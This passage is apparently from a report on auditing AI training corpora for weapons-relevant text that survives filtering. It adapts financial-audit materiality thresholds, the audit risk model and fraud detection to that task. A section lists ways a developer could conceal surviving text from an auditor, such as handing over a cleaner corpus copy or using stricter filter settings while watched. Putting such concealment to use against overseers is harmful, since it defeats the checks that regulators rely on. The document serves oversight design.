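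Rathi and Radford's results are consistent with this doubt but don't settle it. Their largest model trained on roughly 30 times as much text as their smallest, so with the same classifier it also trained on many more medical documents that the filter missed. If a small fixed number of documents were enough to teach medicine, filtering should have become less effective with scale, but it became more effective. However, the unfiltered models used for comparison also trained on more medical text as they grew, which could hide an effect of the number of surviving documents.

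The exposure curve can't separate the effect of the number of surviving documents from the effect of their share of the corpus, because Shilov and colleagues kept the English text fixed and added Spanish, which raised both. A cleaner experiment would put the same surviving documents into corpora of different sizes and test what each model learned. If the models learned equally well, the number would matter and the share wouldn't.

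The risk also depends on how often the surviving text repeats each fact. These experiments count tokens about a whole subject, not how often a model must see one fact before it can recall it. Suppose a model must see a fact 100 times to learn it. If the 5,000 surviving documents each contain a different hazardous fact, the model learns none of them in one pass through the data. If they instead contain 50 facts, each repeated 100 times, it learns all 50. But if a model can learn a fact from a single encounter, the first corpus is more dangerous because it teaches 5,000 facts instead of 50. Counting documents can't distinguish these cases. Reporting recall by distinct text, as the developer must, would help, but documents can state the same fact in entirely different words.

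The content of the surviving text probably matters most, followed by the number of documents. Removing the subjects next to biology gave little extra protection once the biology articles were gone, and models that caught up on the style of medical papers still couldn't answer medical questions any better. Hazardous text's share of the training data is the weakest guide, because a developer can reduce it by adding harmless text without removing any hazardous documents. But none of these experiments kept the number of surviving documents fixed and varied only their content, so this ranking is a judgement from indirect evidence, mostly on models far smaller than those a developer would ask an auditor to examine.

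## Setting the materiality threshold

None of these experiments shows how much surviving text is too much, but an auditor needs a figure before planning the tests. This is because detecting 1,000 hazardous documents among 10 billion takes far more work than detecting 1 million. Financial auditors face the same problem with errors in accounts and follow written rules for it.

### How financial auditors choose a figure

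*Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (External Reporting Board, 2011) is New Zealand's edition of ISA 320, the international auditing standard on materiality. Under this standard, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or combined with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor considers the needs these users share and ignores the unusual needs of any one of them. The auditor may also assume that users know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable care and understand that some figures are estimates.

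The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test from the United States Supreme Court. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Both this test and the international one depend on what a reader of the accounts would do, although the PCAOB's wording looks harder to satisfy.

To plan the work, the auditor has to turn this test into an amount of money. Most auditors start with a percentage of a benchmark in the accounts. The XRB's examples are 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or spending for a non-profit organisation. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) compared the guidance of eight audit firms and found ranges that mostly lay between 3% and 10% of pre-tax profit for listed companies and similar bodies. In practice, auditors chose 5% most often. The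 firms differed more on other benchmarks. For a company with net assets of £500 million, the threshold could be anything from £1 million to £25 million, depending on the firm.

The percentages are only a starting point. In *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper found that the thresholds auditors actually set also varied with the company's revenue and assets, rather than simply following rules of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax income.

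Even so, auditors can come to treat a published range as a rule. *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises the FRC's discussions about the audits of smaller companies. Many participants thought the ranges from the 2017 review had become a standard that auditors were afraid to depart from, even when the users of the accounts would tolerate larger errors. Auditors could treat the first published threshold for hazardous text the same way, even though it would not be based on experience. The financial standard may change too, since the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules a revision of ISA 320 to start in 2027 and finish in 2029.

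### Small amounts that matter

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the best-known warning against relying on a percentage. SEC staff described a company whose errors overstated its net income by 4%. Management and the auditor decided that the errors were immaterial because they were below 5%. The staff accepted 5% as a first step, but wrote that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". The bulletin is the staff's interpretation, not an SEC rule.

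The staff listed circumstances that can make a small error material, and several have plausible counterparts in a training corpus:

| What can make a small error in accounts material | Possible counterpart in a training corpus |
|---|---|
| It turns a loss into a profit | The surviving text lifts the model over a danger level at which the developer promised extra safeguards |
| It affects compliance with regulations or a loan agreement | The surviving text exceeds a limit in a law or a customer's contract |
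| It concerns a part of the business that management has called important | Most of the surviving text concerns the one kind of weapon for which the developer advertises its filter |
| It increases managers' pay | Managers earn a bonus for an early release, and a low reported count makes that release possible |
| It concerns something the company could have measured exactly | The developer forgot to filter a dataset that it could easily have checked |

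Intent also affects whether a misstatement is material. The SEC staff wrote that investors would probably care if managers deliberately misstated earnings by an amount just below the usual threshold. A developer that knew its limit was 20,000 surviving hazardous documents could tune its filter to leave 19,000, and so keep more harmless chemistry text in the corpus. Reporting 19,000 would be truthful, but if the developer reported 5,000, a regulator would have good reason to distrust its other figures, even though the corpus was within the limit.

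The PCAOB accepts that it usually isn't practical to design tests for errors that are material only because of their nature. The auditor therefore uses a numerical threshold to plan the tests, then considers the circumstances of any errors they find.

### Leaving room for errors nobody finds

Suppose the retailer's auditor sets a materiality threshold of $2 million and finds errors of $1.5 million, which the company doesn't correct. If the tests missed another $600,000, the errors total $2.1 million and the accounts are materially wrong. The XRB calls the probability of such an outcome "aggregation risk". Auditors reduce this risk by planning their tests around a lower figure, called performance materiality. The PCAOB uses the term "tolerable misstatement" for a similar figure applied to individual accounts.

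No formula gives the size of this reduction, which auditors call a haircut. Most of the firms in the FRC's 2017 review set performance materiality between 40% and 80% of the overall threshold, choosing lower figures when they saw more risk, such as weak internal controls. Three firms also recommended a lower figure for the first audit of a new client, when the auditor knows the company least, and the FRC considered this good practice. An auditor examining a developer's corpus for the first time would have the same reason to choose a figure near the bottom of the range.

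A margin is also necessary because a training corpus has several parts. Suppose a regulator would object to more than 20,000 surviving documents. An auditor who tested the pretraining, mid-training and fine-tuning data separately, each against the full 20,000, could pass all three with 9,000 in each, and the model would have trained on 27,000. Even a limit of 10,000 for each part would not prevent this, so the auditor has to add up the results and give each part a share of the 20,000 limit. The FRC found one company audit in which the auditor had applied the whole group's threshold to a single part of the group, and called this inappropriate.

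The PCAOB requires a separate, lower threshold for any account in which a smaller error would influence a reasonable investor. Deals between a company and its directors are a typical case because of the conflict of interest. The XRB also cites a pharmaceutical company's research costs, which investors watch closely. In a training corpus, the most detailed and dangerous documents are the obvious candidates for a lower threshold.

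### Whose decision counts

The customary percentages don't work for a training corpus. Five per cent of the documents in the invented corpus would be 500 million, which is 500 times the number of hazardous documents it held before filtering. Five per cent of those hazardous documents would be 50,000, and nothing suggests that anyone would find that number acceptable. A threshold of 5% of profit makes some sense for a company because investors watch its profit. For a corpus, the auditor has to work out a new threshold from what matters to the people who will use the opinion.

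The closest parallel in ISA 320 is the audit of a public body. The XRB notes that the main users there are often legislators and regulators, and that their decisions need not be economic. In the example, the user is a regulator deciding whether the developer may release the finished model for anyone to download. The threshold depends on that decision. The regulator might tolerate more surviving text in a model that stays on the developer's servers, where other safeguards can block dangerous requests.

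The regulator also has to represent members of the public who will never read the audit opinion but would suffer most of the harm from a weapon. In a financial audit, investors who rely on false accounts lose their own money. A company that wants to build products on the model also uses the opinion, but its tolerance for hazardous text left in the data would be a poor guide to the public's.

When accounts have only a few users, an auditor can ask those users what size of error they would tolerate, as participants in the FRC's 2026 discussions suggested. A regulator probably couldn't answer in numbers of documents, but it could more easily describe an outcome it wouldn't accept. For instance, it might refuse the release if surviving text made the model measurably better at answering questions about weapons. Experiments would then have to establish how much surviving text would produce that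 outcome.

The auditor shouldn't set the threshold alone. A higher threshold means less work, so an auditor whom the developer pays might be tempted to set one. When the FRC asked 36 chairs of company audit committees, which oversee the auditor, about materiality, about 6% thought their auditor's threshold was too high. In one case, the committee's challenge led to a lower threshold and a higher audit fee. In the example, the regulator approves the threshold before testing begins.

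In a financial audit, the materiality threshold limits only errors, so if the retailer correctly reports an inventory of $50 million, none of that amount counts towards it. The threshold for the corpus instead applies to all surviving hazardous text, including the 5,000 documents the developer admits to, because a hazardous document can teach the model something even if the developer reports it correctly. If the true number were 12,000, the developer's claim would be wrong by 7,000 documents, but the total would still be below the threshold of 20,000. The regulator might allow the release and still want to know why the developer's figure was so far off.

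### Four ways to express the limit

The regulator could state its limit in at least four ways. The figures below again assume a limit of 20,000 documents.

| Measure | Limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the corpus | 0.0002% of documents | Adding harmless text increases the number of hazardous documents allowed |
| Count | 20,000 documents | A vague document counts the same as a detailed one |
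| Severity-weighted count | 20,000 points | The result depends on weights that nobody has measured |
| Zero for the top tier | No top-tier documents | No test can confirm it |

If the limit is a share of all documents, a developer that added another 10 billion harmless documents could leave in 40,000 hazardous ones. A limit on the number of hazardous documents avoids this problem and is easy to explain, but it does not account for what those documents contain.

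A severity-weighted count tries to correct for content. Experts put each hazardous document in a tier according to how much it would help someone make or use a weapon, and documents in higher tiers score more points. Here are two invented corpora with the same number of surviving documents:

| | Lower tier (1 point each) | Middle tier (10 points) | Top tier (100 points) | Documents | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
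| Corpus A | 4,900 | 90 | 10 | 5,000 | 6,800 |
| Corpus B | 4,000 | 700 | 300 | 5,000 | 41,000 |

With a limit of 20,000 points, corpus A passes and corpus B fails, which seems right. But if the weights were 1, 3 and 10, the totals would be 5,270 and 9,100, and both would pass. No experiment so far shows whether a model learns as much from one top-tier document as from ten lower-tier documents or a thousand. A developer and a regulator could argue for months about the weights, which would largely determine the result of the audit.

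Zero tolerance for the top tier avoids the argument over weights, although experts still have to agree on which documents belong there. It also matches the financial practice of setting a separate, lower level for sensitive items. But based on the developer's own figures, the corpus is unlikely to meet the limit. If 10,000 of the original 1 million hazardous documents were in the top tier and the filter caught 99.5% of those too, 50 would remain, and one would remain even if it caught 99.99%.

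### Whether any tolerance is defensible

Many people would find it indefensible to call 20,000 weapons-relevant documents immaterial. A court can order someone to repay money lost through an accounting error, but nobody can reverse a mass-casualty attack. The public also doesn't choose to take on a model's risks the way investors choose to risk their money. And a developer might stop improving its filter once the amount of hazardous text falls below the threshold.

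The usual objection to a threshold of zero is that no one can meet it or verify that it has been met. Any filter setting that leaves a usable corpus also leaves some hazardous text, and reading all 10 billion documents at one minute each would take one person more than 80,000 working years. Sampling can't prove absence either. If 10 top-tier documents remained in the corpus, a random sample of 1 million documents would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of them.

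This reply shows that zero is the wrong thing to certify, but it doesn't show that 20,000 is acceptable. A developer could get much closer to zero by giving up most web text and training on a small collection vetted by experts. If a regulator thinks the danger is great enough, it should require this, even though the resulting model would probably be much less capable. The regulator would still need to decide how thoroughly to check the vetted collection, which again means deciding how many missed documents would matter. If no one sets a threshold, the number tolerated is in practice however many documents the developer's filter happens to leave.

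The threshold determines the auditor's opinion and doesn't entitle the developer to stop deleting hazardous text once the amount left falls below it. Financial auditors ask management to correct errors well below the materiality threshold and ignore only those that are clearly trivial. All eight firms in the FRC's 2017 review set the limit for clearly trivial errors between 0% and 5% of materiality. With the example's threshold of 20,000 documents, 5% would be 1,000, which is far too many to ignore when deleting a document takes almost no effort. In the example, the developer must therefore delete every hazardous document that anyone finds.

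The objection is strongest for the most dangerous documents, and the example audit partly accepts it in their case. The regulator sets an overall limit of 20,000 documents, but any top-tier document that the auditor finds is material by itself. This rule applies only when a top-tier document is found, so the auditor must not present it as assurance that none remain.

### Thresholds outside financial auditing

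Accountants already apply materiality to subjects other than money. The IAASB (2026), for instance, has published answers to common questions about materiality to support its standard on sustainability assurance. Three other systems set the threshold in different ways.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the rules for these audits and takes much of its vocabulary from financial auditing. It defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". This is nearly circular, because auditors use the threshold to reach those conclusions. ISA 320 avoids this by referring to users' decisions.

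The regulation gives no number, and auditors may express the threshold in words or figures. They must describe the threshold they chose before testing and disclose any later change to their methods, which makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the results. Corpus auditors could adopt this rule unchanged. The European Commission also expects auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks, though they may comment on them. Corpus auditors should be more careful about adopting this practice, because a developer could choose a benchmark its filter already met.

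Published audits under these rules set thresholds for individual obligations. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), an audit of the social network X, covers the duty to name a single point of contact for the authorities. BDO applied no materiality to this duty because of its nature, presumably meaning that a platform either has a contact point or doesn't. Ernst & Young's audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025) assessed compliance "in all material respects" and gave its thresholds in appendices covering the individual obligations. The developer's claim likewise needs a threshold for the number of surviving documents but allows no tolerance for parts such as the hash, which either matches the audited corpus or doesn't.

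In the EU's emissions trading system, independent verifiers check the greenhouse gas emissions that power stations and factories report. The EU's 2018 verification regulation sets the materiality level at 5% of reported emissions for most installations and 2% for those that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. A percentage works reasonably well here because the verifier is checking the accuracy of a reported total and every tonne counts the same. If auditors applied a percentage to hazardous text that survives filtering, a developer whose filter left more of it behind would be allowed a larger error. At the 5% level, a developer that reported 5,000 surviving documents could be wrong by 250, while one that reported 100,000 could be wrong by 5,000.

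The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its threshold on potential harm. Its "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms, whether a plant handles 80 kilograms a year or 8 tonnes. In the larger plant, 8 kilograms is only 0.1% of the material, and its loss is very hard to detect by measurement alone, so inspectors also use seals and cameras, and the IAEA keeps the threshold the same.

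The IAEA's approach is the best model for a corpus because it starts from the outcome the regulator wants to prevent. The IAEA can use physics to estimate how much plutonium a weapon needs, but no comparable science exists for text. Plutonium in one weapon also can't be used in another, whereas a model can repeat what it learned from a single document to any number of users. The example therefore follows the IAEA's reasoning but starts from a much less certain figure.

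### The example threshold

Suppose researchers train a series of models with increasing amounts of hazardous text and first detect an improvement in weapons knowledge at 100 million tokens. This figure is invented, like the rest of the example. The regulator divides it by a safety factor of 5, because the developer's model may learn more from each document than the researchers' models did and the tests may miss small improvements. The average document has 1,000 tokens, so:

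threshold = tokens at first detectable gain / (safety factor × tokens per document)

= 100,000,000 / (5 × 1,000) = 20,000 documents

The auditor sets performance materiality at half the threshold, or 10,000 documents, which is one per million in the corpus. Since the corpus held 1 million hazardous documents before filtering, the threshold corresponds to 98% recall and performance materiality to 99%. The developer claims 99.5% recall, which would leave 5,000 hazardous documents, well within both limits. However, the documents missed by a keyword list like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would be enough on their own to reach the threshold.

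Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were:

| Assumption changed | Threshold (documents) | Performance materiality (documents) | Developer's figure of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 | Below both |
| Gain first detectable at 10 million tokens | 2,000 | 1,000 | Above both |
| Safety factor of 2 | 50,000 | 25,000 | Below both |
| Safety factor of 10 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Equal to performance materiality |
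| Hazardous documents average 5,000 tokens | 4,000 | 2,000 | Above both |
| Performance materiality at 75% | 20,000 | 15,000 | Below both |

The amount of text at which a gain appears is the least certain assumption. The fine-tuning experiments measured something different, but they give an idea of how uncertain it is. If the regulator used the 100,000 tokens that undid the medical filter, the threshold would be 20 documents, and the developer's claim would be 250 times that. If it used the 305 million tokens that failed to undo the biology filter, the threshold would be 61,000 documents. The haircut, which auditors discuss at length, has very little effect on the threshold by comparison.

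The point at which a gain is first detectable also depends on the test. A crude test detects a gain only after the model has trained on a lot of hazardous text, which raises the threshold and helps the developer. The regulator should therefore choose the test, or at least require evidence that it can detect small gains. But a very sensitive test may detect an improvement too slight to help anyone build a weapon, which would make the threshold stricter than the regulator's decision requires.

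Document length matters because hazardous documents may be longer than average. Scientific papers, for example, are much longer than most web pages. If hazardous documents average 5,000 tokens, the 5,000 surviving documents contain 25 million tokens, more than the 20 million the threshold allows. Repeated training could also lower the threshold. If the model learns as much from a second pass through the data as from the first, two passes would halve the threshold to 10,000 documents.

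The threshold also applies to only one definition of hazardous text. When a second team of experts read the definition more broadly, the number of surviving documents rose from 5,000 to 25,000, which is above the limit. But the extra documents were borderline cases and probably less dangerous than the original 5,000. The researchers who look for the first detectable gain have to use the same definition as the auditor, or the auditor's count can't be compared with the threshold.

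An auditor may learn during the audit that one of these assumptions was wrong. The PCAOB requires auditors to reconsider materiality when new information would change what matters to a reasonable investor, and to adjust their tests if the threshold falls. If early samples showed that hazardous documents averaged 5,000 tokens, the auditor would have to lower the threshold to 4,000, and the developer's own figures would no longer support its claim.

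## Using the audit risk model to plan the work

With the threshold set at 20,000 documents, the auditor has to decide how much testing to do. The auditor first chooses how much audit risk to accept. The audit risk model relates that choice to the testing required:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

The product is the chance that three things all happen: the corpus held a material amount of hazardous text before filtering, the developer's filter and checks left a material amount in, and the auditor's tests missed it. The auditor assesses inherent and control risk and sets detection risk. Rearranging the formula gives the highest detection risk the auditor can accept:

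detection risk = audit risk / (inherent risk × control risk)

In the example, inherent risk is 1, because the developer's estimate of 1 million hazardous documents before filtering is 50 times the threshold. Suppose the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%. If control risk is 1, detection risk can be no higher than 5%. If control risk is 0.5, the limit is 10%, and if control risk is 0.2, the limit is 25%. An auditor with good evidence that the filter works can therefore use a smaller sample.

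A control risk of 0.2 means the auditor sees a 20% chance that the filter has left a material amount of hazardous text. This is different from the share of hazardous documents the filter misses. A filter that missed 20% of them would leave 200,000, ten times the threshold, and control risk would be 1. For planning, the PCAOB measures these risks against tolerable misstatement, so the auditor in the example designs tests to catch 10,000 surviving documents, not 20,000.

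The PCAOB uses an audit risk of 5% only as an illustration. It tells auditors to consider how a misstatement could affect users of the accounts and what it would cost to reduce the risk. Given the possible harm from a weapon, a regulator might insist on an audit risk of 1%. The highest acceptable detection risks would then be 1%, 2% and 5%.

### Analytical procedures and tests of details

Auditors have two main ways to find a misstatement with substantive tests. Analytical procedures check whether figures make sense together. If the retailer's inventory rose by 40% while its sales and purchases stayed flat, for example, the auditor would want to know why. Tests of details examine individual items, such as boxes in a warehouse or documents in a corpus. The PCAOB splits detection risk into the risk that analytical procedures and any other substantive tests miss a material misstatement (AP)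 and the risk that tests of details then miss it too (TD):

detection risk = AP × TD

The table gives the highest acceptable TD for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 1. An AP of 1 means the auditor does not rely on analytical procedures.

| Control risk | AP = 1 | AP = 0.5 | AP = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 50% | No test of details needed |

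When control risk and AP are both 0.2, their product is already 4%, which is below the 5% target. The PCAOB notes that a test of details may then be unnecessary. For a corpus, this would mean giving an opinion without reading any of its documents. But SEC staff point out in *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that financial auditors should include tests of details in their response to any "significant risk", meaning one that needs special attention. Surviving weapons-relevant text would surely qualify, so the auditor in the example always samples documents.

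Analytical procedures are also likely to be weak here. An auditor could compare the share of documents the filter deleted with the share it deleted from last year's corpus. But the filter in the example deletes about 11 million documents, most of them harmless, and 10,000 missed documents would change that total by only about 0.1%. Normal differences between two years' web pages could easily hide such a change. The comparison might still reveal a gross failure, such as a dataset that never went through the filter. Unless the auditor has a better analytical procedure, AP should stay close to 1.

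The PCAOB's version of the model also assumes that auditors almost always recognise a misstatement when they examine it. That assumption doesn't hold for experts who disagree about borderline documents. Suppose the auditor accepts the corpus only if a random sample turns up no hazardous documents, and chooses a sample large enough for a detection risk of 5%. If the experts recognise only 70% of the hazardous documents they read, the true detection risk is about 12%.

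### Rating each source separately

Setting inherent risk at 1 for the whole corpus is correct but doesn't help the auditor decide where to look. The PCAOB's *AS 2110* says that the components of an account can carry "significantly differing risks", and so can the parts of a corpus assembled from many sources.

The international standard on risk assessment places inherent risk on a spectrum, according to how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be. The XRB lists the factors an auditor considers: complexity, subjectivity, change, uncertainty, and susceptibility to management bias or fraud. Here is how an auditor might apply them to broad types of source:

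| Source | Considerations | Initial rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Technical detail is common, and judging whether it is hazardous takes expertise | High |
| Patents | Applicants must explain how an invention works, but most inventions have nothing to do with weapons | Medium |
| Forums | Most posts are short and off the subject, but the content changes quickly | Low to medium |
| Non-English text | The subjects are as varied as in English, but fewer qualified experts can read each language, so any estimate is less certain | One step above similar English text |
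| Scanned documents | They include technical books and reports, and errors in converting images to text make some hard to judge | Medium to high |

These ratings are reasoned guesses, and the auditor would need to check them with small pilot samples. The categories also overlap. For example, a scanned paper in French belongs to three of them, so the auditor has to assign each document to one category to avoid counting it more than once.

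The inherent risk ratings must also ignore the filter. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors decide which risks are significant without considering the effect of the company's controls. If the auditor suspects that the filter works badly on one source, they should account for that in control risk, because raising the inherent rating as well would count the same problem twice.

Suppose scientific papers make up 1% of the corpus, or 100 million documents, but contained half of the hazardous documents before filtering. One paper in 200 was then hazardous, compared with about one document in 20,000 elsewhere. An auditor who applied the corpus-wide average of one in 10,000 would expect 10,000 hazardous papers instead of 500,000. If the filter missed just 2% of the hazardous papers, the 10,000 left behind would be enough to reach performance materiality. If the forums held only 5,000 hazardous documents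 before filtering, they couldn't reach that figure on their own even if the filter missed all of them.

If the auditor rates five sources separately and accepts a 5% audit risk for each, the chance of missing an excessive amount in at least one is about 23%, assuming the risks are independent. To keep that chance at 5%, the auditor would have to accept only about 1% for each source.

### Objections to the formula

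The formula's factors are often correlated. The PCAOB calls them "independent risks", yet it defines AP and TD as the chance of missing a misstatement that the earlier safeguards have missed. Multiplying the factors is valid if the auditor assesses each one in this way. Detection risk is then the chance that the auditor's tests miss the hazardous documents that this filter missed. These are probably harder to recognise than hazardous documents in general, because a document that is hard for a classifier to recognise may also be hard for an expert.

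To see how much this can matter, suppose that half of all corpora contain mostly clear-cut hazardous documents and the other half mostly borderline ones:

| Type of corpus | Control risk | Detection risk | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Borderline | 35% | 45% | 15.75% |
| Average | 20% | 25% | 8% |

An auditor who multiplied the average control risk by the average detection risk would get an audit risk of 5%, but the true figure is 8%. The error grows if the auditor uses the developer's tools. For example, an auditor who used the developer's classifier to choose which documents to read would tend to overlook the same documents as the filter did. In the worst case, the tests would catch nothing the filter missed, and audit risk would equal control risk, which here is 20%.

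Bad management can also raise several factors at once. The PCAOB gives the example of an ineffective control environment, where poor oversight and a weak commitment to integrity at the top can give managers an opportunity to manipulate the accounts. A developer with careless leadership might collect riskier data, maintain its filter badly and give the auditor unreliable records.

The inputs are also judgements, even when auditors write them as probabilities. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 200* lists audit risk among the matters that call for professional judgement, and the PCAOB describes the values in its worked table as the auditor's "subjective assessment". Auditors don't always make these judgements consistently. *Risk assessment and internal controls*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, discusses inconsistency under an earlier version of the international standard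 and suggests that unclear wording may have partly caused it.

Small differences in judgement matter because the formula turns them into different amounts of work. If one auditor scores "moderate" control risk as 0.5 and another as 0.3, they get detection risks of 10% and 17% from the same evidence. Financial auditors can draw on long experience of which companies' accounts turn out to be wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for filtered corpora, so a control risk of 0.2 would be little more than an opinion.

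A regulator most needs to know how likely an accepted corpus is to be bad, meaning that it still holds a material amount of hazardous text. The formula doesn't give this probability, even with perfect inputs. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 corpora, half of them bad, with a detection risk of 10%. The auditor misses 50 of the 500 bad corpora. If the auditor never rejects a sound corpus, 550 corpora are accepted, of which 50, or 9.1%, are bad. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, because it divides the same 50 by all 1,000 corpora examined, including the 450 that were rejected.

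If p is the probability that a corpus is bad before the auditor's tests (inherent risk × control risk) and d is detection risk, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that an accepted corpus is bad = pd / (pd + 1 − p)

Plans with the same audit risk of 5% can give very different answers:

| p | Detection risk | Audit risk from the formula | Probability that an accepted corpus is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 5% | 5.9% |
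| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The last row looks absurd but follows from the inputs, because if every corpus is bad, every corpus the auditor accepts is bad too. Auditors set control risk at 1 when they haven't tested the controls, without meaning that failure is certain. This is a sensible precaution for planning, but it means the number isn't an ordinary probability.

Tests that sometimes reject sound corpora make the regulator's figure worse. If the auditor in the example wrongly rejected 20% of the sound corpora, it would accept 400 sound and 50 bad ones, so 11.1% of the accepted corpora would be bad. The European Commission's rules for platform audits define audit risk as the risk of any incorrect opinion, which includes wrongful rejections. By that definition, audit risk would be 15%, since the auditor would be wrong about 150 of the 1,000 corpora. An auditor who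 quotes an audit risk figure therefore has to say which definition the figure uses.

### Why auditors might still use it

The PCAOB offers the model as a planning aid that some auditors find useful, and says it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula" covering every relevant factor. The model is useful for planning because it correctly requires an auditor who trusts the filter less to test the corpus more. It also makes the auditor write down assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden, and a regulator can challenge a control risk of 0.2 much more easily than a general statement that the filter seemed good.

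An auditor can allow for most of the objections by planning more cautiously than the formula requires. With p at 0.5, a detection risk of 5.3% instead of 10% would lower the probability that an accepted corpus is bad to 5%. To allow for factors that rise together, the auditor can assess control risk higher than the evidence alone suggests. The auditor also has to revise the plan if the tests contradict it. If a sample contains far more hazardous documents than expected, that is evidence that the auditor assessed control risk too low.

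The auditor in the example starts by setting inherent and control risk at 1, which makes detection risk 5%. The auditor can lower control risk only after testing the filter. The 5% is a planning target, and the auditor shouldn't present it to the regulator as the chance that the corpus is bad.

### Deliberate concealment

So far, we have assumed that the developer might be wrong about its corpus but isn't trying to deceive anyone. According to the PCAOB, fraud usually involves an incentive or pressure, an opportunity, and an attitude that excuses it, though an auditor may identify a fraud risk when only one is present. A developer could easily meet all three conditions. It needs a favourable opinion to release its model, it controls the files and the filter, and its managers may think the threshold is pointless.

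The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which takes effect for financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, requires auditors to treat the possibility that managers override controls as a fraud risk at every company, however honest the managers seem. The IAASB says auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, especially fraud by managers, because managers can alter records and get around the safeguards that constrain other employees. It also warns that procedures that find errors well may not find fraud.

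Random sampling is one of those procedures. Suppose the developer trains its model on one version of the corpus and gives the auditor a cleaner copy. The auditor could read all 10 billion documents in the copy without finding anything wrong. If the auditor sees a 2% chance of this kind of deception, audit risk can't fall below 2%, however large the sample. SEC staff accordingly tell auditors not to respond to a fraud risk merely by increasing sample sizes. The auditor needs a different kind of evidence for each form of concealment:

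| Possible concealment | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| The developer hands over a cleaner copy of the corpus | File hashes recorded during training, compared with those of the audited files |
| It leaves a dataset out of the inventory | Storage, download and purchase records kept by people who didn't prepare the inventory |
| It deletes hazardous documents after learning which ones the auditor will read | A hash of the whole corpus, taken before the auditor draws the sample |
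| It uses stricter filter settings while the auditor is watching | Dated logs of earlier filter runs, and tests at times the developer can't predict |

The hash in the developer's claim identifies the files the auditor examined but doesn't prove that the developer trained on them. Training records could show that it did, but the developer keeps those records and could falsify them. Records from an outside company, such as a cloud provider that stored the data, would be harder to fake. Interviewing engineers separately might also reveal contradictions, and the IAASB requires auditors to investigate inconsistent answers.

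Under the EU's platform rules, the European Commission already counts an intentional misrepresentation in the testing environment as a misstatement, and it requires auditors to choose their samples without interference from the platform. Auditors who have reasonable doubts about information from the platform must change their methods to get the evidence they need.

SEC staff caution that "trust but verify" can bias an auditor who starts from a belief that managers are honest. The IAASB requires auditors to design tests that don't favour evidence supporting management's claims, and to compare management's past estimates with what later happened to look for signs of bias. At a second audit, the auditor could check whether the developer's earlier estimates of surviving hazardous text had all turned out too low. At a first audit there are no earlier estimates to check, so evidence from outside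 the developer is more important.

The IAASB accepts that even a well-planned audit can miss fraud, but says this doesn't justify settling for "less than persuasive audit evidence". If the auditor can't confirm that the audited files are the ones used in training, a low detection risk applies only to the files the developer chose to hand over.

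## Testing the filter and the procedures around it

To lower control risk below 1, the auditor in the example must test both the filter and the way the developer runs it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the American standard for auditing a company's internal controls, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. A control is well designed if it would prevent or catch a material misstatement when competent people carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if they actually carry it out that way.

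Filtering can fail because the filter is inadequate or because people don't apply it properly. An English-only keyword list can't support a claim that covers documents in every language, however reliably it runs. Even if a classifier is excellent, any hazardous text in a dataset will remain if an engineer forgets to run the classifier on it.

The PCAOB also ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually give. Asking staff about the control gives the least and is never enough by itself. Watching them work gives more, inspecting records gives more still, and repeating the control independently gives the most.

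### Following documents through the pipeline

An audit of controls often begins with a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction from its origin to the company's books, using the same records and software as the staff. For a corpus, the auditor might follow a web page and a scanned paper from download to the final training files. At each step, the auditor asks the engineer in charge what should happen to the document, then checks whether it did.

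The PCAOB recommends asking questions that go beyond the single item. For example, an auditor could ask whether the pipeline treats the remaining documents as safe if the classifier crashes halfway through a batch. The auditor should also ask how the pipeline handles long documents, because a classifier can read only a limited amount of text at once. The classifier that O'Brien and colleagues used could read 8,192 tokens, so they split longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the cut-off.

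The auditor then checks that every data source went through the filter. For each source, the number of documents before filtering should equal the number kept plus the number deleted. In the example, 10 billion documents went in and the filter deleted about 11 million, so about 9.989 billion should remain. Even a small gap can be enough to reach performance materiality. If 2 million scientific papers, or 0.02% of the corpus, were never filtered and one in 200 is hazardous, as in the earlier example, they would contain about 10,000 hazardous documents, which reaches that threshold. Synthetic text and replacement documents need the same check, since developers may add them after the main filtering run.

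For every batch, the developer's logs should show the date, the versions of the keyword list and classifier, and the cut-off. If the developer improved its filter in June, text that the old version passed in January would still be in the corpus. An auditor who gives an opinion on a company's controls at a certain date can usually ignore controls that the company replaced before that date. But the PCAOB says the auditor should test the old controls if they matter to the assessment of control risk. Old versions of the filter do matter to it, so the auditor has to test every version that processed text still in the corpus, unless the developer runs the newest version over all of that text.

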